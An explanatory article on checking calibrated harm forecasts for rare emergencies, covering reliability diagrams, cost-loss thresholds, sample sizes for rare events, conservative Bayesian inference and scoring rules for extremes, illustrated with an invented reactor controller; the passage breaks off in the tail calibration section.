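# Acting on harm forecasts that cannot be checked against rare emergencies

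## What is a calibrated harm forecast, and how does it lead to action?

A harm forecast is a stated probability that a specified harm will occur if someone takes, or does not take, a given action. Examples include "This reactor has a 2% chance of exploding in the next minute unless the controller shuts it down" and a surgeon's estimate that one patient in fifty will die of an operation. Weather services and hospitals have used such forecasts for decades. Automated systems now produce them too, and some act on them without human involvement. A bad forecast can then immediately lead to a bad action, and some actions are irreversible, meaning that their main effects are impossible or impractical to undo.

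The forecasts with the most at stake are often about events so rare that there is almost no record to check them against. It helps to start with forecasts that people can check.

### Calibration and the reliability diagram

A forecaster is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often the harmful event happens. For example, about 2% of the cases to which it gives a 2% probability turn out harmful. In *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) write exact calibration as E[Y | f(X)] = f(X), where X is the information the forecaster has, f(X) is the probability it states, and Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

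Calibration is a property of a series of forecasts, because a single forecast of a 2% chance of an explosion is compatible with either outcome. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) traces the idea to weather forecasting and says that judging calibration requires a large and varied set of forecasts. In its example, a forecaster put the chance of rain at 40–49% on 15 occasions, and it rained on 8 of them, or 53%. That looks like a slight underestimate, though 15 cases is a small sample.

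A calibrated forecast can still be uninformative. If a controller gave every state of its reactor the same probability of explosion, equal to the long-run average, its forecasts would be calibrated but would not help in deciding when to shut the reactor down.

The usual check for calibration is a reliability diagram. To make one, an analyst sorts past forecasts into bins by stated probability, such as 0–10% and 10–20%. For each bin, the analyst plots the share of cases in which the event happened against the average stated probability. The forecasts in a bin are calibrated if its point lies on the diagonal, too high if it lies below, and too low if it lies above.

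The shape of a reliability diagram can depend heavily on the choice of bins. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, drew such diagrams for 86 daily rain forecasts at Niamey, Niger, over one rainy season. For one forecasting method, changing from nine equal bins to ten or eleven produced drastically different diagrams, and the ten-bin version had a sharp spike near 25% that came from a bin with few forecasts. They propose an algorithm that chooses the bins from the data, assuming that events do not become rarer as the stated probability rises. Applied to the forecasts of the European weather centre ECMWF, the algorithm merged everything between roughly 40% and 81% into a single bin, in which it had rained 48% of the time.

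Choosing bins is even harder for harm forecasts, because nearly all of them are close to zero. *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations* (2026) starts with 101 narrow bins and merges them until each holds enough forecasts. It also caps bin width at ten percentage points, since otherwise the sparse upper range would merge into one broad, misleading bin. Bins ten points wide are still coarse for a reactor, because forecasts of 0.1%, 0.8% and 2% would all fall into the same bin and mistaking one for another would go undetected.

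### Right on average, wrong in the tail

The tail is the rare, extreme end of a range of outcomes, with few or no observations. For a river, it is the floods higher than any on record. A forecaster can be calibrated overall and still be badly wrong about the tail, for a mostly arithmetic reason.

The expected calibration error, a common summary of the diagram, averages the gaps between stated and observed frequency across the bins, weighting each bin by its share of the cases. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) computes it this way, with ten bins for 750 cell images. Suppose a reactor controller makes a million forecasts, of which 999,000 concern calm conditions and are accurate. The other 1,000 are forecasts of 2% where the true figure is 0.8%. The error in that group is 1.2 percentage points, but the group's weight is one in a thousand, so the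 expected calibration error is 0.0012 percentage points and the controller looks almost perfectly calibrated.

Rossellini and colleagues turn this into a general bound. If their overall measure of miscalibration is at most δ, the average error within any range of forecasts is at most δ divided by the share of forecasts in that range. The guarantee weakens as fewer forecasts fall in the range. If δ is 0.0001 and the range holds one forecast in a thousand, the average error could be as large as ten percentage points, so the bound is useless for a decision that depends on a difference of one point.

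This happens with real scores. In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited a commercial score that American health systems used to pick patients for extra care. They used synthetic records generated from the original ones and read the score as a prediction of how many chronic conditions a patient has. The score looked very accurate overall, with an average of 1.35 conditions predicted and 1.36 observed. But in the 3% of cases with kidney disease and the longest history of illness, it predicted 4.3 conditions and 7.7 were observed. Predictions that were too high for healthier patients had cancelled out those that were too low for the sickest. The score was read as predicting a count rather than a probability, but errors cancel in the same way for both.

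A program that predicts early whether an AI agent will complete its task shows a similar pattern. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) reports pooled gaps of 0.017 and 0.042 for the program's two outputs, and 0.14 in the worst group. In medical statistics, *On the calibration of survival models with competing risks* (2026) finds that current models generally have trouble staying calibrated on less frequent events.

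Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024) show in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* that a forecast can meet the standard definitions of calibration and still be miscalibrated for extreme outcomes. They distinguish how often the outcome passes a high threshold from how far beyond it the outcome then goes, and a forecaster can get either one right and the other wrong. The rare group can be audited by itself, but Modenesi and colleagues warn that an audit may find no error in a group simply because the group is too small. The number of cases needed to detect an error has to be calculated separately.

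### The action threshold

Suppose an automatic controller runs a chemical reactor. If the reaction starts to run away, the controller can inject a quench, a substance that stops the reaction but permanently ruins the reactor. Using the quench would cost 50 million, in whatever currency. An explosion would cost 5,000 million, counting the deaths, the plant and the damage around it. This invented example assumes that the quench always works.

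Weather forecasters' standard way of analyzing such choices is the cost-loss model. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, traces it to papers by Allan Murphy from 1966 and 1977. Protective action costs C. If the event occurs and nobody has acted, the loss is L. There are four possible outcomes, depending on whether anyone acts and whether the event occurs.

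| Outcome | Action? | Harm without action? | Cost | For the reactor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | Yes | Yes | C | 50 million |
| False alarm | Yes | No | C | 50 million |
| Miss | No | Yes | L | 5,000 million |
| Correct rejection | No | No | 0 | 0 |

A false alarm is an emergency action taken when no harm would have followed without it, such as a quench set off by a broken temperature sensor. A farmer who covers a crop against frost can check the thermometer in the morning to see whether the frost came. But after a quench there may be no way to check, because the injection has stopped the process that would have shown whether the alarm was false.

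Now let p be the probability of harm without action. Acting costs C whatever happens. Holding back costs L with probability p and nothing otherwise, so on average it costs p × L. Acting is cheaper when p × L > C, which is the same as

p > C/L.

The ratio C/L is the action threshold. In an example from Palmer and Richardson (2014), *Decisions, decisions…!*, a precaution costs a tenth of the loss, so the user should act on any forecast above 10%. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) applies the same rule to sending an AI system's answer for review. If the chance of a fault is 30%, review is worthwhile when it costs 20% of the loss it prevents, but not when it costs 40%. When the possible loss is enormous, the threshold is very low. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on a machine-learning weather model, notes that preparing for an extreme event is often worthwhile even at a small probability.

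For the reactor, C/L is 50/5,000, or 1%. The controller's forecast is 2%. At that probability, holding back would cost 100 million on average, against 50 million for the quench, so the controller injects. But if the true figure is 0.8%, holding back would have cost only 40 million on average, and a forecast 2.5 times too high has led the controller to destroy the reactor wrongly.

Such an error is not unusual. Modenesi and colleagues also examined APACHE IVa, a score that intensive care units use to benchmark their mortality. In a low-risk group that made up half of the audited stays, predicted mortality was more than twice the observed rate. Intensive care provides thousands of outcomes to check predictions against, while reactor explosions are too rare to allow such a check.

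A single false alarm or hit does not show whether the decision to quench was right. Suppose fifty reactors each have a true 2% chance of exploding. Quenching all fifty costs 2,500 million and prevents one explosion on average, which would have cost 5,000 million. The policy is right even though, on average, forty-nine of the fifty quenches are false alarms. At a true 0.8%, it takes 125 quenches on average to prevent one explosion, at a cost of 6,250 million, so the policy is wrong. Mistakenly quenching at a true 0.8% wastes 10 million on average, whereas mistakenly holding back at a true 2%, because the controller's stated probability was 0.8%, wastes 50 million.

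The rule assumes that someone will put a number on L, even where the loss includes human suffering, as Palmer and Richardson openly state. It also minimises the average loss, which may not be what an operator cares about. Stephenson works through a month of daily forecasts of a hazard that occurs on one day in thirty, with C/L at 10%. The average loss is lowest when the warning system raises false alarms on 8% of harmless days, but very large losses are kept smallest when it raises them on 23%. An operator who worries more about very large losses than about acting unnecessarily therefore has a reason to act when the forecast probability is below C/L.

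The most important assumption for the controller is that the forecast is calibrated. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) derives C/L as the best threshold only for a perfectly calibrated forecast, and calibration on average is not enough. In *Reliable Decisions with Threshold Calibration*, Sahoo, Zhao and colleagues studied forecasts of how long hospital patients will stay, used for decisions that depend on a cutoff. Forecasts that were calibrated on average still gave wrong estimates of the losses from those decisions. Accurate estimates required separate calibration among the cases on each side of the cutoff. For the reactor, one side consists of the states in which the controller would inject, which it has hardly ever encountered.

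### Chance and model uncertainty

A stated 2% can express two quite different conditions. One is chance: the outcome varies even for someone who understands the process completely, as with the toss of a fair coin. The other is model uncertainty, doubt about which description of the world is right, as when engineers disagree about whether a reaction speeds up or dies down above a certain temperature. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, ask whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A reader without Swahili may be as unsure as before a coin toss, but a dictionary settles the matter. (They call the two kinds aleatoric and epistemic, and keep "model uncertainty" for a narrower part of the second.)

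The controller's 2% could be pure chance, if two in every hundred reactors in this state explode. It could also be an average of two models, with a weight of three quarters on one in which the danger is 0.8% and one quarter on another in which it is 5.6%. Quenching would be a mistake if the first model is right, but a much smaller one than holding back if the second is right. The cost-loss rule treats both versions of the 2% alike, and rules that work with a range of probabilities start by questioning whether it should.

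*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that whether more data removes model uncertainty depends on where the data come from, although people often describe model uncertainty as the kind that more data removes. In Young's construction, a hidden bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability and determines the outcome in region B. The bit has no effect in region A, where outcomes are fair coin tosses. A learner that sees only region A therefore learns nothing about B, however many observations it gets, while a single observation from B reveals the bit. If a small share of the data comes from B, the amount of data needed grows in inverse proportion to that share.

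For the reactor controller, region A is years of normal operation and region B is a runaway reaction. The analogy exaggerates the difference between them, since the same chemistry governs both and normal operation usually provides some evidence about that chemistry. Still, a longer record of normal operation may add very little support for the 2% figure.

### What is different in an emergency

Emergencies supply few past cases, and the conditions in them differ from those in the training data. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this difference can matter in a test of AI models that classify satellite and aerial images. Models trained on such imagery had a calibration error of 0.023 on two sets of clean images, but the error rose to 0.44 under heavy simulated cloud. Two common remedies, rescaling the stated confidence and averaging several models,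 could not counteract the decline. A third roughly halved the error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images. The models' confidence scores also did not reliably indicate when they were wrong. Under the thickest cloud, the models were right only 15% of the time on average and remained overconfident, so a rule to hold back when confidence is low would have caught almost none of their errors.

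Time is also short. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that the source of uncertainty may not matter to an agent that must decide at once; distinguishing between sources is useful when the agent can postpone the decision or gather information first. A controller with only seconds to act has little time for either, and holding back is also a decision that may lead to an explosion.

Finally, there is only one chance to act. Calibration justifies a policy over many cases, but Jessica Hullman stresses in a blog post on calibration and decision-making that it does not measure how good an individual decision is. Daniel Lakeland, a reader of the post, asked what frequency could correspond to a 30% chance of rain in Los Angeles on one particular day. For rain, one can at least collect other days with the same forecast. Losses from rare events do not average out either. By Stephenson's formulas, as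 events become very rare, the spread of total losses relative to their mean approaches one over the square root of the expected number of events. For a plant with an expected 0.01 runaway reactions in its lifetime, the spread is ten times the mean.

The controller has a sound rule, a threshold of 1% and a stated harm probability of 2%. What should it do when nobody can check whether harm occurs in about 2% of the cases where it states that probability?

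## How many emergencies would it take to check a forecast?

To check a forecast of a 2% chance of explosion, someone has to collect emergencies in which the controller forecast about 2%, let each one run its course without the quench, and count the explosions. Statisticians can calculate in advance how many emergencies that takes, and the calculation is easiest when no explosion happens.

### The rule of three

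Suppose that every emergency has the same unknown probability p of ending in an explosion, independently of the others. The chance that n of them in a row end harmlessly is (1 − p)ⁿ. A long harmless run is unlikely if p is large, so it counts as evidence against a large p. By convention, statisticians rule out any p under which the run would have had less than a 5% chance. The largest p that survives solves

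(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

If the reactor has five emergencies a year and none causes an explosion in ten years, the bound is 3/50, or 6%. That record is too short to tell whether the true figure is 2% or 0.8%, since fifty harmless emergencies in a row would happen 36% of the time at 2% and 67% of the time at 0.8%. Lowering the bound to the 1% action threshold takes about 300 harmless emergencies, or sixty years. Even if the true figure is 0.8%, which makes holding back the right policy, the chance of 300 emergencies without an explosion is only about 9%.

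### How far must a car drive?

The best-known use of this arithmetic concerns self-driving cars. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) used the 2013 death rate on American roads, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, as their benchmark. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Google's test fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles by 2015.

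That figure is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. Estimating the death rate to within 20% takes far more driving, since precision depends on the number of deaths counted. With x deaths, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96/√x of the estimate, so a 20% margin requires (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. At the human death rate, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving by the same fleet. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it exists, takes 11 billion miles. If they are only 5% safer, it takes 215 billion. Injuries are about seventy times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that the cars match the human injury rate.

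On a mailing list for safety engineers in December 2025, Derek Jones called the 400-year figure silly, because 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that RAND was asking how to show that a vehicle is safe before anyone allows its mass use. Aviation regulators likewise have to judge a new airliner before it has a record. Jones is right that a larger fleet would shorten the wait, but reaching the same precision would still take about 96 deaths.

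### The reactor's 490 emergencies

For the reactor, the useful question is whether the true figure is 2% or 0.8%, which lie on opposite sides of the action threshold. Suppose that the plant's owners assume 0.8% unless the record shows otherwise. They accept a 5% risk of wrongly concluding that the danger is higher, and they want an 80% chance of detecting a true 2%. With the normal approximation to the number of explosions, the required number of emergencies is

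n = [(1.645 × √(0.008 × 0.992) + 0.842 × √(0.02 × 0.98)) / (0.02 − 0.008)]² ≈ 490.

The values 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. At five emergencies a year, the test takes about a century. If the owners instead assume 2% until the record shows that the danger is lower, the same formula gives about 650 emergencies, or 130 years.

The test would consist of counting explosions, so it would settle the question only after the harm that the forecast was supposed to prevent. On average, 490 emergencies would produce about four explosions at 0.8% and about ten at 2%, and eight or more would count as evidence for the higher figure. A company with a hundred identical reactors could finish the test in a year, but it would have the same number of explosions. If the true figure is 2%, holding back 490 times costs 24,500 million more on average than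 quenching every time.

### Why the real number is larger

After a quench, nobody can observe whether the reactor would have exploded. Because the controller quenches whenever its stated probability is above 1%, a century of operation would produce no outcomes for forecasts of 2%. The record would cover only emergencies that the controller rated as less dangerous, so it might show that some of those ratings were too low, but never that a forecast of 2% was too high. Occasional overrides by a human operator would not fill the gap, because operators would tend to override the controller when they had reason to think the danger was slight. The owners could get an unbiased sample by withholding the quench at random in one emergency out of ten, but collecting 490 cases would then take a thousand years. Developers of self-driving cars face a milder form of the problem when a test driver takes over.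 Kalra and Paddock note that developers analyse such incidents afterwards to judge what the car would have done by itself. The developers can only estimate this, because they never observe the outcome.

Software updates also make a forecast harder to check. Littlewood and Strigini observe in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that a repair may introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much worse that fault could make the program. They see no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the program for a long time without the repair causing a failure. A death in testing would usually lead to a redesign, and Zhao, Robu and colleagues point out in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) that the redesign could make the data on deaths obsolete. If the reactor's owners retrain the controller every year,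 each version goes through about five emergencies. Five harmless outcomes are compatible, at the 95% level, with an explosion probability as high as 45%.

The calculation also treats all emergencies as alike. One may start with a failed cooling pump and another with a contaminated ingredient. A true average of 2% could combine 5% for the first kind with 0.5% for the second. The controller should then quench when a pump fails but not when an ingredient is contaminated, yet a test on the pooled cases would only confirm the 2%. Testing four kinds of emergency separately would take about 490 cases of each, or nearly four centuries in all. Conditions also change while the evidence accumulates. The benchmark for human drivers fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

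### What software engineers found in 1993

Engineers had met the same obstacle with aircraft software two decades earlier. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system whose probability of failing during a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. At that limit, the mean time to failure is about ten billion hours. Testing one copy would take over a million years, on average, to produce the first failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

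Butler and Finelli also examined reliability-growth models, which extrapolate from the falling failure rate of a program as programmers remove its bugs. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over the first six bugs. Extending that trend, they calculated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and that finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years of testing.

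The reactor's target of 1% is modest by comparison, and 490 trials would be quick to run if each took a fraction of a second. But real emergencies occur only five times a year and may end in an explosion. Butler and Finelli found that testing can be practical for very slow systems. A program that receives one input a day in use, but can be tested on each in a tenth of a second, could meet the aircraft standard after 1.3 years of testing. Looking back on the problem after twenty years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheaper computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible. The main doubt is then whether the test equipment and the method of identifying failures can be trusted.

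Their 1993 paper approached the matter through belief. Someone with no prior view of a program's failure rate, who has watched it run for a time t₀ without failing, should give the probability that it will run for a further time t as

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, this is one half, so a thousand hours without failure support only even odds of another thousand. By similar reasoning, twenty harmless emergencies support about even odds that the next twenty will all be harmless. Littlewood and Strigini also give an example in which an observer concludes, after 1,000 hours without failure, that a program has an even chance of lasting a million hours. To reach that conclusion, the observer must have put the chance at nearly 46% before the test, so the test added only about four percentage points.

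### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers know something about how a reactor or a car will behave before they build it. Bayesian inference can use this knowledge. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and revises it as results arrive. When failures are very rare, however, the revised distribution depends heavily on details of the prior that no one can justify.

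*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) proposes conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor has to specify only a few facts about the prior. In the main example, the assessor states an engineering goal ε, a confidence θ that the true failure rate is no higher than ε, and a floor, which is the lowest rate that is physically possible. Infinitely many priors fit these statements, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest final confidence in the claim under test.

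If no failures have occurred, finding this worst prior is straightforward. To make the evidence for safety as weak as possible, the probability θ has to sit exactly at ε, the worst rate that still meets the goal. The remaining 1 − θ has to sit just above p, the limit that the assessor hopes to establish, because a rate barely above the limit is the hardest one for a harmless record to rule out. After n failure-free miles, the confidence that the rate is at most p is

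θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Zhao and colleagues applied this to RAND's benchmark, with the goal of a car a hundred times safer than human drivers. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the car meets the goal needs 69 million miles without a death to become 95% confident that it is at least as safe as a human driver. An assessor who starts at 10% needs 476 million miles, compared with RAND's 275 million. The second assessor needs more miles because going from 10% to 95% multiplies the odds by 171, while going from 90% to 95% roughly doubles them, from 9:1 to 19:1.

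Deaths change the comparison completely, as these figures from Zhao and colleagues show (in millions of miles, for 95% confidence).

| Deaths seen | Limit claimed, per 100 million miles | Classical method | Bayesian, all rates equally likely beforehand | Conservative Bayesian, 90% prior confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.09 | 275 | 275 | 69 |
| 1 | 0.412 | 243 | 1,150 | 3,880 |
| 43 | 0.872 | 4,970 | 6,400 | 78,900 |

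Where there are deaths, the classical figures are for a weaker claim, that a car with the stated rate is better than a human driver, so it is fairer to compare the conservative figures with the ordinary Bayesian ones. For 43 deaths, the conservative figure is still twelve times the ordinary Bayesian one. The worst prior in these cases puts its 90% on almost perfect cars, at the floor of one death in 10¹⁵ miles. The deaths all but rule out such cars, which leaves the other 10% of the prior. The result therefore depends on the floor, which nobody can check by driving. By the same formula, a floor of one death in 10¹² miles would cut the result from 78,900 million miles to about 45,000 million.

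The method can also apply evidence from one software version to the next. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is no worse, the new version needs another 19 million miles to support the claim of human-level safety. If the assessor is only 80% sure, the new version needs 170 million, more than the old version needed. Zhao and colleagues explain that the assessor started with a strong belief that the old version met the engineering goal, but has only the weaker belief that the new version is no worse than the old one.

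Suppose the reactor's engineers are already 90% confident, from laboratory tests of the chemistry, that the chance of an explosion in this kind of emergency is at most 0.1%. They would then need about 83 harmless emergencies to be 95% confident that the chance is below the 1% threshold, compared with 300 under the rule of three. If the tests had left them only 10% confident, they would need about 570.

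Zhao and colleagues warn that no single prior is the worst case for every question, and that using the wrong one produces unjustified optimism. This matters for the reactor because the action threshold applies to the average probability of an explosion rather than to a 95% bound. Before any emergencies, the worst average consistent with the engineers' 90% confidence is about 10%, since an explosion could be certain if they are wrong. After only four harmless emergencies, the worst average falls just below 1%, and the controller should hold back. If the engineers start at 50% confidence, reaching that point takes about thirty harmless emergencies. Four harmless emergencies are almost no evidence by themselves, so nearly all the support for holding back comes from the engineers' initial 90% confidence.

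Whether that is an improvement depends on where the 90% comes from. Prior evidence helps when someone can check it separately and more easily than the forecast. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a simple safety system that can stop a car without machine learning, so engineers can verify it by established methods. Laboratory tests of the reactor's chemistry could also provide such evidence, if they reach the temperatures of a real runaway reaction.

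In other cases, using a prior only replaces one unchecked assumption with another. At a prior confidence of 95%, the conservative formula requires no test miles. A developer might support its prior by arguing that its methods have always produced safe systems. Assuming no prior knowledge, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the next product a probability of success of (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n successes in n attempts, so eight successes out of eight would justify 90%. But each of those eight products counts as a success only if it met its own reliability target, and establishing that takes the same long period of operation. The eight must also resemble the new product, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no measure of similarity between software projects.

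### Which measures of calibration can data settle?

So far we have considered how to check a single number. A controller produces many forecasts, and its owners may want to test its calibration as a whole. Under some measures of calibration, no amount of data is enough to do that.

Without bins, the expected calibration error compares each stated probability with the frequency of harm at that exact value. If the controller can output 2.013% or 2.014%, each value may occur only once, and one outcome is not enough to estimate a frequency. Rossellini and colleagues prove that no procedure can guarantee a low error of this kind in all circumstances unless its forecasts mostly take a limited set of values. A controller that rounds every forecast to 0.5%, 1%, 2% or 5% could pass a test of this error, given enough cases of each, but one that reports on a continuous scale could not.

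Another measure, the distance from calibration, is how far the forecasts are from the nearest set of perfectly calibrated ones. It can be estimated from data, but a good score may be useless for making decisions. Suppose one emergency in a hundred would lead to an explosion, and the controller states 0.99% for those and 1.01% for the harmless ones. A constant forecast of 1% would be perfectly calibrated, so the controller is only 0.01 percentage points away. With a threshold of 1%, it would quench in every harmless emergency and in none of the dangerous ones.

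Rossellini and colleagues propose a compromise, the cutoff calibration error, which underlies their bound on the error within a range of forecasts. It is the largest value, over all ranges, of the average error in a range times the share of cases in that range. Operators can estimate it from data, and a low value limits how much they could gain by moving the threshold. But the proven margin of error for the estimate, at 95% confidence, is about 22.4/√n. For 490 cases the margin is just over 1, which is uninformative because the measure cannot exceed 1. The perverse controller above has a cutoff calibration error of about 0.01, and the proven margin takes five million cases to shrink to that size. The constants in such proofs are usually pessimistic, so real estimates should be more accurate, though hardly accurate enough for five emergencies a year.

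Certifying a system also requires a pass-or-fail decision, which a score alone does not provide. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2026) presents pass-or-fail tests of calibration, mainly for forecasts of quantities such as temperature or a robot's position. Valentin notes that calibration in each individual case cannot be tested from a finite sample, so the tests check whether forecasts and outcomes agree over many cases. The tests can be one-sided, so that a system fails for overconfidence but not for excessive caution, and they can allow a small tolerance. For example, a year of daily temperature forecasts failed a two-sided test because the forecasts were slightly biased, but passed a one-sided test with a tolerance of two percentage points.

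Neither refinement suits the reactor. Excessive caution destroys a reactor worth 50 million, so a test that checks only for too little caution misses one of the two errors that matter. Valentin typically allows a tolerance of one to five percentage points, but 2% and 0.8% differ by only 1.2 points. Even with no tolerance, his one-sided test has a margin of about 12 points at 100 cases and 5.5 points at 490. Reducing the margin to 1.2 points would take about 10,000 cases.

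Valentin also describes a monitor that updates its evidence after every case and may raise an alarm at any time, which suits a plant where emergencies are infrequent. To test 0.8% against 2%, the monitor would multiply its running total by 2.5 after each explosion and by 0.988 after each harmless emergency, and raise the alarm when the total reaches 20. If the true figure is 2%, that takes roughly 470 emergencies on average. The owners don't have to set the length of the test in advance, but they would still see about as many explosions as in the fixed test.

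## Can forecasts of extreme events be scored, or extrapolated from milder ones?

Checking the controller's 2% forecast by counting explosions would take about a century, so the reactor's owners have good reason to want a faster method. They could score the forecasts with extra weight on disasters, or they could study the many occasions when the pressure rose a little too high and extrapolate to the pressure at which the reactor bursts.

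### Grading forecasts by disasters

A scoring rule gives each forecast a penalty based on what the forecaster stated and what happened. One such rule, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for harm and 0 for no harm. A 2% forecast that a reactor will explode gets a penalty of 0.0004 if the reactor survives and 0.9604 if it explodes. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. If the true chance of an explosion is 0.8%, a forecast of 0.8% gets an average penalty of 0.00794, while a forecast of 2% gets 0.00808.

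The difference is tiny, and the score provides no more information than a count of explosions would. Over 490 emergencies, a controller that always forecasts a 2% chance of explosion scores better than one that always forecasts 0.8% if there are seven or more explosions, and worse otherwise.

Public debate usually looks only at the cases that ended badly. The forecaster's dilemma is that when people grade forecasts only after a catastrophe, "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy". *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of the earthquake that killed 309 people at L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009. In 2012 a court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter, after a trial over their failure to warn the public. Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists three years later. If the owners graded only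 the emergencies that ended in explosions, a controller that always stated 100% would have a perfect Brier score, while a calibrated forecast of 2% would have a penalty of 0.96, close to the worst possible.

Lerch and colleagues demonstrated the effect with 10,000 simulated outcomes. Each outcome was the sum of a part that a forecaster could foresee and a larger part that was chance. The perfect forecaster reported the foreseeable part. Another forecaster ignored that part and always gave the long-run average. The "extremist" knew the foreseeable part but added 2.5 to every forecast.

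| Forecaster | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, largest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Long-run average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist scores better among the largest outcomes because chance usually contributes a lot to outcomes that large. When the outcome is 2, the perfect forecaster's average forecast is only 0.67, while the extremist's is 3.17, which is slightly closer.

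Choosing cases by the forecast instead of the outcome, as a reliability diagram does, avoids this problem. But forecasters who know the selection rule can exploit it. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (Taggart, 2021) shows how with two imaginary systems for forecasting rainfall. Suppose an agency compares them only when at least one forecasts 20 mm or more. One team can then raise a lower forecast to 20 mm whenever it expects 20 mm to beat its rival's forecast, so that the case counts. If the agency compares them only when the first system forecasts that much, the first team can avoid any comparison by lowering any higher forecast to just below 20 mm.

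A sounder approach is to grade every case with a score that emphasises high values. Suppose the controller forecasts the whole distribution of the peak pressure, so that for every level z it states a probability F(z) that the peak will not exceed z. The threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score is

∫ w(z) × (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz,

where y is the actual peak and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the peak was at most z and 0 otherwise. This is the Brier score added up over all levels, with a weight w(z) that can be zero below some high pressure. It remains proper, and a forecaster who always predicts extreme peaks pays for it in every calm case. Taggart extends the idea to forecasts that consist of a single number. His scores measure the average loss that users suffer by acting on the forecasts, for users whose decision thresholds lie in the range of interest.

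### What scores cannot distinguish

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) proved in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that every proper scoring rule can fail to detect a forecast that is badly wrong about the far tail. For any true distribution, if a heavier tail is possible, some forecast with the wrong tail has an average score arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution.

The proof mixes a small amount of a heavier-tailed distribution into the true one. Suppose the pressure in the reactor can never exceed a certain ceiling, and a forecaster gives 99.99% weight to the true distribution and 0.01% to one with no ceiling. The forecast now allows any pressure, however high, and would do so with any weight above zero on the second distribution. But the average score worsens only roughly in proportion to that weight, so it can come arbitrarily close to the score of the true distribution.

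Asking the forecaster for the ceiling itself does not help, because no scoring function makes the true ceiling the only best answer in all cases. Suppose one distribution has a ceiling of 10 and another a ceiling of 20. Any mixture that gives the second some weight, however little, has a ceiling of 20. As that weight rises from 0 to 1, the answer "10" gradually goes from scoring better on average than "20" to scoring worse, so at some weight the two answers tie, even though only 20 is correct. Brehmer and Strokorb prove the same for the tail index, which describes how quickly probability falls as values get larger. Allen and colleagues extend the result on proper scoring rules, showing that grading with a whole set of them does not solve the problem.

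Researchers dispute how much this matters in practice. Ólafsdóttir, Rootzén and Bolin (2023), in *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts*, reply that the same trick works on ordinary forecasts. Mixing in a tiny share of a second distribution can give a forecast almost any variance with hardly any effect on its score, yet nobody concludes that scores are useless for ordinary forecasts. In their view, scores remain useful for quantities such as the largest rainfall of a year, for which past years provide a sample. They add that no score can be used to evaluate a forecast in regions where there are no data. If a forecast misplaces a share ε of its probability, n observations cannot reveal the error when n × ε is small.

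Brehmer and Strokorb note that users mostly want something less extreme than a ceiling or a tail index, such as the level that one outcome in a thousand exceeds, and that scores handle such quantities better. The reactor's owners, for example, need the probability of exceeding one particular pressure, which a proper score can grade in principle. Their difficulty is the one that Ólafsdóttir and colleagues describe. Over fifty emergencies, the difference between 0.8% and 2% amounts to 0.6 expected explosions.

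### Tail calibration

Since a score can overlook a wrong tail, Allen and colleagues propose checking the tail directly. Their definition of tail calibration starts by splitting the probability of an extreme outcome in two. For a high threshold t,

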